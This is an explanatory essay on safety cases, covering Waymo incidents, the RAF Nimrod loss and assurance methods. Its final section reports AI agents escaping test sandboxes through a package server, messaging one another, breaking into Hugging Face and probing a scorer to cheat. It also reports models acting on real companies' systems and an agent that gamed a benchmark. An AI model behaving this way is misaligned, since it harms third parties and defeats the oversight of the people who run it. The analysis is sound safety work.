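These statistics leave out dangerous acts that do not end in a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop sign extended while children get on or off. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record illegal passing. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 cases involving Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo had finished updating its software on 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a formal record of the defect and the software change, so no car had to go to a workshop.

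The law on school buses is easy to write into a specification, but it was wrong to assume that the software would recognise when the law applied and keep the car stopped for as long as it did. In the Atlanta case, Waymo said that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to its car as it left a driveway. Testing the rule with a bus in full view would not reveal that problem.

Evidence from a bystander's phone and from cameras on the buses made the problem public. The bus cameras were good assumption monitors, in the Bosch proposal's terms, because they did not depend on the car's software. But they belonged to the school district, and nobody had installed them to check Waymo's safety case.

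Waymo completed the update about eight weeks after the Atlanta video, but it did not fully fix the problem. The Austin district recorded further cases afterwards, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading, a simple degradation strategy that would have reduced service. Waymo kept operating during those times and relied on the software.

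Waymo's published criteria already covered this kind of failure. Under "rules of the road", the company measures success rates per encounter for the traffic laws it considers most important, and under "field safety" it can suspend all or part of the service. Without the targets, an outsider can't tell whether those laws included the ones on school buses, or how many illegal passes Waymo would have tolerated before suspending any service.

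### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and according to the company they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm their assessment of the situation. The power failure produced so many requests at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars waited in the road for a response.

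Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. If 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 40 a minute. No car waits long when 30 requests arrive each minute, but when 100 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting.

The failed assumption was that confirmation requests would arrive more or less independently. One dark signal affects the few cars near it, but a power failure affects signals across the city at once. Waymo said it had introduced the requests out of caution in its early days and would now adapt them to its larger fleet. So the assumption was probably reasonable at first and became wrong as the fleet grew, even though the streets and the way each car drove had not changed.

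A useful monitor would have measured the length of the queue and triggered a response before the staff fell behind, for example by sending cars to the kerb or refusing new passengers. By the time cars were stranded, people could notice the problem without a special monitor. Waymo announced within days that it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation, but it will not be clear whether that is enough until there is another large power failure.

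One of the twelve criteria, "impeded progress", also covers this type of failure. It includes stops and strandings, and Waymo sets its targets with the planned size of the fleet in mind. An engineer who reviewed a single car waiting for help at a dark traffic light might well approve of its caution. The danger came from hundreds of cars waiting at once, possibly in front of a fire engine.

### What simulation can add

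Simulation lets a developer repeat rare and dangerous situations after every software change, without putting anyone at risk. Waymo uses it to calculate a predicted collision rate, which combines real collisions with counterfactual simulations. In a counterfactual simulation, engineers take a recorded event, such as a near miss, and calculate what would have happened under different conditions, for instance with new software in control.

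The result depends on how closely the simulation matches the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this question and distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence when its conditions are easier than reality and fail to expose a fault, and false alarms when it produces failures that would not happen on the road, which wastes engineers' time. For the hospital shuttle, a simulator in which no wheelchair moves faster than 2 m/s creates false confidence.

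About three-quarters of the studies try to make simulations more realistic, and the rest only measure the gap between simulation and reality. They concentrate on what the sensors detect and how other traffic behaves. Fifty studies deal with the realism of surrounding traffic, but only 12 deal with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. This imbalance matters for counterfactual simulation because people nearby would have reacted differently if the new software had braked earlier than the old, and their reactions cannot be known from the recording of the original drive.

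A more realistic picture may not make a test more informative. A simulated street may look more realistic to a person while the car's software still detects objects in it more easily than on a real street. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one of the things that could differ between simulation and reality, such as sensor data, the car's behaviour, its physical motion and the safety outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that even these studies do not establish which differences change a test's result.

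More direct evidence comes from running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track. Suppose a developer runs 200 scenarios both ways. The shuttle passes 180 in the simulator but fails 9 of those on the track, so 5% of the simulator passes were misleading. The developer can use that figure when judging similar scenarios, but not for those too dangerous or unusual to stage on a track.

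Simulation could have helped with both of Waymo's failures. Once the Austin buses had recorded illegal passes, engineers could rebuild each encounter and test every new software version on it. That would check for a known fault but would not find new cases, such as another partly hidden bus. For the power failure, a simple simulation using the number of cars, the number of staff and the time taken to answer a request would have been enough, without realistic images, provided somebody had thought to switch off all the traffic lights together.

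### Who decides what is enough

US law requires vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk, and Waymo decides for itself which targets show that its service meets this standard. In 2021 the company proposed that federal regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases, as Favarò and colleagues describe. It also accepts that industry and regulators will eventually have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but thinks they first need to settle which measurements to use.

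States can impose their own conditions. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo cites the state motor vehicle department's approval, dated 21 November 2025, of the operational design domain for its driverless service. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) notes that such a domain does not specify what the system must be able to do within it. The paper proposes 21 behaviours for developers to test, such as stopping at signs and responding to emergency vehicles. The list, which is only illustrative, has no separate entry for a stopped school bus.

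European law gives a public authority a larger role. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a fully automated vehicle, and it must report on safety once the vehicle is in service. The manufacturer still proposes the acceptance criteria, but the authority could refuse approval if it found one too weak. No American federal agency makes that decision before a robotaxi goes into service.

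As of October 2026, the UN regulation, which also requires a safety case and monitoring in service, is not yet in force because the objection period runs until the end of January 2027. Its standard of a "competent and careful" driver would address the complaint that the average motorist is too low a standard. But an authority would then have to decide how such a driver behaves, and crash databases do not record which drivers were careful.

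UL 4600 also calls for a safety case and for measurements after release, but it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It sets no general limit on crashes or injuries. In the definition quoted by Favarò and colleagues, "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk "as determined in the safety case". The developer therefore argues both that the limit in its safety case is right and that its product meets it, and an independent assessor can challenge either argument.

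If a regulator chose a numerical limit, it would need mileage as well as crash reports to enforce it. IIHS found that the American reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless cars. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and exclude incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and kept 22%.

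## The Nimrod safety case

Waymo's full safety case is private, so nobody outside the company can check its argument line by line. Investigators have checked the safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), in that detail. The safety case was completed in 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, then led an independent review of the loss and published it as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

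### How the fire started

The aircraft, XV230, had just refuelled from a tanker in mid-air. The review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that some of this fuel had most probably overflowed. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the fuel probably escaped through a blow-off valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in again through joints and seals, and collected in a compartment called a dry bay, where it touched the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire-extinguishing system.

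Some doubt remains about the cause, because enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's board of inquiry considered a leaking fuel coupling as likely as an overflow, but new evidence led Haddon-Cave to favour the overflow. If he is right, every part of the aircraft worked as its designers intended. Leveson's model allows for accidents of this kind.

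The manufacturers had built the danger into the aircraft over two decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through the duct during flight. In about 1989, it added permanent refuelling equipment, which gave fuel a new route to a pipe that the air conditioning kept hot.

### How the safety case treated the danger

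From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, put BAE Systems' charge at several hundred thousand pounds.

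BAE Systems listed the fire danger from the duct as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of all hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself. It called H73 "tolerable" and graded an explosion in the bay "improbable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". He also said that a higher grade would have led to further action.

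Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Much of the evidence existed before the accident, so this conclusion does not rest on hindsight alone. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could overflow during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. In November 2004, while the safety case was in progress, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call".

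### The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway

Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew, so gaps in it did not worry them much.

The fleet's history was weaker evidence of safety than those involved in the safety case thought. The Military Aviation Authority mentions three earlier Nimrod losses. One aircraft hit several birds, another stalled too low to recover, and a third had to ditch after a fire that the crew could not suppress. None had the same cause as the loss of XV230, but with that record the aircraft could not be assumed safe without further examination.

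The 30 years also covered different versions of the aircraft. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about 16 years when the team finished the safety case. For an observer with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 16 ÷ (16 + 5), or 76%, chance that another five years would pass without such a fire, and so about a one in four chance of losing an aircraft. The calculation is crude and, if anything, too favourable, because the airframes were ageing and the RAF was using them more heavily.

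### Reforms

Haddon-Cave recommended changes in eight areas, from procurement to the care of old aircraft. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons how the government would implement them, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The changes included a new military aviation authority.

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen general shortcomings of safety cases. Many were too long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, or described an aircraft as it was designed decades earlier. Outside consultants often wrote them without help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, very few people knew that the Nimrod safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

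Similar complaints had come up in the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. But he proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" and change their definition. The existing definition required a structured argument that a system is safe. The new one would have required "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable), so the writers would at least have had to name the risks.

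The reforms have been only partly successful. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors, and the Military Aviation Authority teaches them. But the authority still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that a system is safe. Its own audits found that people had a poor understanding of what a robust safety case was. Too often the safety case was a collection of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim that the system was safe.

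### Leveson's objection

Leveson doubts that better management would be enough. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she criticises the safety case approach itself. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. This confirmation bias doesn't require dishonesty, and a long file can make it worse, because almost any system has some evidence that it is safe. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could cause a loss, as they do in her hazard analysis.

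The Nimrod case supports her objection, since the team believed the conclusion before it started work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the same case to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

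Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support Leveson's boldest criticism. He accepts her reminders about the limits of safety cases but finds no proof that safety cases don't work. The North Sea data can't settle the matter alone, because offshore installations also got a different regulator and better equipment after the Piper Alpha explosion. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any improvement came from safety cases.

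Others ask whether the bias is specific to safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and safety-case regulators. They saw no difference in how assessors approached the two and no systematic bias. This is one person's impression, and it concerns the assessors more than the people who write the case.

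Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write them at the end of a project. But they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

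### Arguing by eliminating doubts

If the bias comes from the task of showing that a system is safe, changing the task may reduce it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a method called eliminative argumentation. Engineers list the reasons why a claim could be false, called defeaters, and try to eliminate each one. Confidence in the claim grows as they eliminate more defeaters.

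A defeater can attack an argument in three places. Take the claim that *fuel in the Nimrod's dry bay will not cause a catastrophic fire*, and suppose that the evidence for it is a low leak rate from fuel couplings:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a hot pipe in a place that fuel can reach.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the leak rate may not match the leaks that mechanics actually repair.
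- An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim. Even if the couplings never leaked, fuel could get in by another route.

Applied to the whole Nimrod argument, the method would have raised at least five doubts. The answers come from the Military Aviation Authority.

| What the safety case relied on | Possible defeater | What a check would have found |
|---|---|---|
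| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Leaks are more common than that | There were 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews also use it at other times | They used it routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | Parts of the duct are exposed | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition, and some parts had none |
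| A system detects and puts out fires in the bay | The system does not cover this bay | The bay had neither detection nor suppression |
| Fuel reaches the bay only from inside the aircraft (unstated) | Fuel can also get in from outside | Fuel from the blow-off valve could run back and re-enter the fuselage |

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the leak rate was wrong. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million hours of flying, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. Even if the rate applied to each coupling separately, and each aircraft had 100 couplings, 34 aircraft would have had to fly all year without landing.

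The other claims made this error harder to notice, because they looked like separate layers of protection. Suppose a reader believed that each of the other three stated protections failed in only one case in 100. A fire would then require a leak and three rare failures:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻¹² per flying hour

In reality, the duct was in use during flight, the insulation had gaps, and there was no fire suppression system. Most leaks still caused no fire, presumably because the fuel did not reach an exposed part of the pipe. The claim about suppression was especially harmful because a reader who believes that a system will put out any fire has less reason to ask how one might start. The misleading arguments in the Bosch analysis had the same effect.

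Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein record progress as a pair of numbers, here 0|5, meaning that engineers have eliminated none of five defeaters. They don't turn the pair into a percentage, because some defeaters matter much more than others. A score of 5|5 would not prove the claim, since it counts only the doubts that somebody has raised.

The method therefore depends on who raises the doubts. A team that already believed the Nimrod was safe might have listed five trivial doubts and eliminated them all. A mechanic from Kinloss could probably have supplied the first four rows of the table from memory. The overflow would have been harder to identify, because someone would have had to connect an observation during refuelling with a hot pipe in a different part of the aircraft. Every answer can also raise new doubts, so the team has to decide when to stop.

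### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International in California, developed a broader method called Assurance 2.0. Engineers using it still argue for a positive claim, but they keep the defeaters and the answers to them in the file so that a reviewer can see which doubts they considered.

They also aim to make every step of the reasoning deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This makes gaps easier to notice. For example, "we have dealt with each hazard on the list" does not imply "the aircraft is safe" without the further claim that the list contains every serious hazard, which needs its own evidence. The Nimrod argument would have failed before a reviewer reached that further claim, because 40% of the hazards were still open.

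Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its alternatives. A drawing that shows a fire suppression system is weak evidence that a particular aircraft has one, because the drawing could exist even if nobody had installed the system. A photograph of the bay would be much better evidence. Years without a fire are also weak evidence that the design is safe, because they are fairly likely even if the design causes one fire in 30 years.

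Under Assurance 2.0, a case must be "indefeasible" to be accepted. The people responsible must be confident that they have looked hard enough for defeaters, and that no credible new information would change their decision. They list any remaining doubts and judge whether these are small enough to accept. The Nimrod team got that judgement wrong. Assurance 2.0 makes it more visible and gives an independent reviewer more to question, but it would not help if the reviewer approved the file unread, as QinetiQ did.

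### Evidence on whether assurance cases work

There is little evidence that either method, or assurance cases in general, makes systems safer. A single failure, such as the Nimrod's, shows what can go wrong but not how often. Inquiries examine safety cases mainly after accidents. If a safety case leads an engineer to move a pipe and that prevents a fire, there is no accident to investigate, and few people outside the project hear about it.

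William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments and in 2006 published a taxonomy of the fallacies they found, which included circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. Their survey shows that experts write and approve faulty arguments. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad.

Others have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, but seldom test the technique in a controlled experiment or against past cases.

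An invented example shows why a plausible answer is not enough. Suppose an argument has five sub-claims, four with 95% confidence and one with 20%. One technique averages these figures and gets 80%. Another treats the sub-claims as independent, multiplies the figures, and gets 16%. Either result could look reasonable in a paper, depending on the example, and neither would change if the argument left out the most dangerous hazard.

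A direct test of the reply to Leveson would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant faults in a safety case and give it to two groups of reviewers, asking one to judge whether it supports its claim and the other to list defeaters. If the second group found many more faults, that would be good evidence for eliminative argumentation. Very few controlled experiments of this kind have been published, and most of what is known comes from worked examples, case studies and the opinions of practitioners. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was known even about what safety experts thought of assurance cases.

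Habli and colleagues point out that one could ask the same questions about any safety activity. This is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it also means that a regulator choosing between a safety case and a detailed rulebook has little experimental evidence for either.

### The risk that the argument is wrong

Even without such evidence, a reader of a safety case can allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were concerned with very small estimates of very large risks, such as the chance that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. A calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The reader also needs to know how likely the argument is to be unsound, and how dangerous the system would be in that case:

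P(accident) = P(accident | sound) × P(sound) + P(accident | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of an accident at 10⁻⁹. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would then be 10⁻⁴. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is about 100 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

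| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The claimed risk falls to 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The chance of an unsound argument falls to 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The risk with an unsound argument falls to 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The second row shows that a more impressive calculation would hardly reduce the total. The developer would do better to have someone check the argument, or to add protection that works even if the argument is wrong. A real fire suppression system in the bay would have given the Nimrod such protection.

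The formula is a standard rule of probability, but it is hard to find the numbers to put into it. Nobody knows what fraction of safety cases are unsound. A reader who knew that 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open would have chosen a far higher figure than 1 in 1,000, though the formula doesn't determine how much higher.

Strigini has since worked on the same problem with two colleagues from the work on conservative Bayesian inference. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), he observes that expensive analyses showing the probability of an accident to be as low as required often turn out to be wrong. Even the best analysts cannot be completely sure of such a claim, so he does not attribute these errors to dishonesty. He also acknowledges that airline travel is remarkably safe.

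As an illustration, he imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% prove much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger on a new model who knows nothing else about it accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

These percentages are invented. A planned study of airworthiness directives, the orders that require airlines to correct faults in certified aircraft, may help replace them with real ones.

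Strigini suggests two ways to reduce the figure. One is to add a backup claim, a weaker limit that should hold even if the main claim is wrong. The other is to operate the system under strict monitoring, since the worst possibilities become less likely if it flies for a long time without surprises.

Conservative Bayesian inference can be used to calculate the effect of both. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a model meets the 10⁻⁷ limit but has no idea how unsafe it is if it doesn't. In the worst case, a model that misses the limit crashes just rarely enough to have had no accidents so far. After n flights without an accident, the risk on the next flight is then at most about 0.04 ÷ n, plus roughly 10⁻⁷ for the models that meet the limit. The last column of the table adds a backup claim, which the regulator fully trusts, that the risk is never above 1 in 10,000.

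| Flights without an accident | Highest risk on the next flight | With the backup claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |

The backup claim helps most at the start, when there is little experience to rely on, and makes no difference after about 10,000 flights. A regulator could therefore allow a few monitored flights first and more as the record grows.

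The Nimrod's 30 years of service would not have earned the same credit, because Strigini counts only operation without surprises. The fleet had a leaking fuel coupling every fortnight and a burst hot-air duct in 2004.

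## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents under test

The burst duct in 2004 was a warning that should have prompted someone to re-examine the Nimrod safety case. OpenAI also had warnings in 2026, weeks before AI agents it was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had assumed that the test environment was cut off from the internet.

It is harder to argue indirectly that an AI agent is safe than that the shuttle is, because the shuttle has one route and one job, whereas the model behind an agent can take on almost any task. An agent can also search for ways around the conditions its developers assume.

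Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from two accounts published on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. The transcripts were too long for them to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out misleading analysis.

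### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The agent proves the attack works by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents from doing harm. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and could install software only through an internal package server.

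On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that server. They also used the server as a message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on its servers and copied internal data, including four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards.

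Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. METR's explanation is probably better for this period, because it is based on about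 1,300 transcripts as well as the messages.

### The warnings

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server | A team at OpenAI sees some of this activity at about that time, but the server stays in use |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
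| 4–5 July | The package server fails, and responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the server, blocks the known routes and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual account activity | By the next day, OpenAI has connected its agents with the break-in and stopped the test |

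Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had contained the attack and gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face used logs to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion partly because the passwords and keys in their files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

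On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the monitor raised an alarm and the responders correctly traced its cause. But there was no degradation strategy, such as a rule that a test must stop when agents leave their assigned environment. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response.

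The repair in early July held for less than two days. Littlewood and Strigini had argued that only a long period without failures gives confidence in a repair. Their argument concerned faults triggered by an unlucky input, whereas here hundreds of agents were looking for the next fault.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

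### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also reached real companies' systems during hacking tests. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the disclosure. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the environment. In three of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models accessed the production systems of three organisations. The models carried on as if these systems were part of the exercise, despite evidence that the systems were real.

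Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. If such runs occurred at random, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of finding none of the three. The one-in-47,000 rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system, because most runs may have given it no opportunity. Estimating that would require knowing how many runs had internet access.

Anthropic called the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers want. The misconfiguration was a human mistake, but the models' behaviour matters too, because a careful human tester who found signs of a real company would have stopped to ask.

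| Assumption | What could reveal its failure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes cannot reach the internet freely | Network monitoring | A team at OpenAI in May, and Hugging Face as the victim in July |
| Agents in separate sandboxes cannot communicate | Records of activity on the package server | OpenAI's responders in June, although the leaders of incident response did not see its significance |
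| Every task has a legitimate solution | A count of the tasks that no model has solved | ExploitGym's creators, who estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way |
| Anthropic's partner environment has no internet access | A connection test before each run | Anthropic, when it reviewed the runs |

OpenAI's barriers also shared a weakness, because both allowed the agent to use the package server. When the network controls blocked an agent that had escaped its sandbox, it got round them through that server. Since the incident, OpenAI has called for overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Poddey and colleagues' double barrier needs the same independence.

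### Two gaps between a test and the world

Krentsel and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, explain both incidents with what they call the two-gap framework. They developed it for software that AI agents write, and use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a data store |
|---|---|---|
| I | What the responsible people want | The store returns whatever a customer saved |
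| R | The written requirements | The store answers requests correctly and quickly |
| W | The real world | Customers save values that nobody can predict |
| M | The model of the environment used for testing | A benchmark saves values that it generates by a rule |
| P | The program | The agent's new version of the store |
| E | The evaluator | Correctness tests and a speed measurement |

An agent keeps changing the program P until E(P, R, M) = pass. The requirement gap is the difference between the requirements R and what people want, I. The model gap is the difference between the model M and the world W. Both gaps are similar to the Bosch paper's deductive gap, but the framework separates mistakes about what people want from mistakes about the world.

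The data store in the table is a real example. A key-value store saves a value under a name, called a key, and returns it on request. An agent had to make one faster. It noticed that the benchmark generated all its values from one starting number, called a seed, so it wrote a program that kept only the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it. The program passed every correctness test and ran about six times as fast, but it didn't store the values its users gave it.

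Suppose the benchmark computes each value it saves by multiplying the key by seven and keeping the last three digits. It saves 884 under key 412, since 7 × 412 = 2,884. The program can apply the same rule and return 884 without having stored anything. If a hospital saves a patient's blood group under key 412, it gets back 884 instead of the blood group.

The developer has to repair the gaps in both the requirements and the benchmark. Adding "the store must keep any value it receives" to the requirements is not enough, because the program still passes a benchmark with predictable values. Unpredictable test values would expose this program, but if nobody has specified how long values must last, another program might pass by keeping them only until the test ends. Krentsel and colleagues would change both the requirements and the benchmark. They would also add a monitor that compares returned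 values with the originals, and release the new version to a small group first.

The third gap, called the evaluation gap, exists when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the written requirements under the modelled conditions, for example because a test skipped some inputs. A mathematical proof can close this gap. But, as Smith argued in 1985, no proof can show that the requirements (R) or the model (M) are right.

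For a few systems, engineers can test every possible input. An 8-bit adder adds two numbers from 0 to 255, starting again from zero after 255, so it has only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. Even then, the test covers only the arithmetic, not whether the chip overheats.

The OpenAI incident has a clear model gap, because OpenAI assumed an isolation that didn't exist. Krentsel and colleagues also find a requirement gap, arguing that the task rewarded solutions without stating that agents had to find them inside the test environment. METR's evidence makes this less convincing. Agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The scorer didn't enforce that rule, which better fits the definition of an evaluation gap. The distinction affects the repair, because a clearer instruction would have done little if agents already knew they were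 breaking the rules.

### Why optimisation finds the gaps

The shuttle's limit of 2 m/s was an honest mistake, and nothing in the shuttle was searching for speeds that the tests left out. But an optimising agent tries many solutions and keeps the ones that score best. If skipping part of the real work improves the score, the agent will favour a program that skips it.

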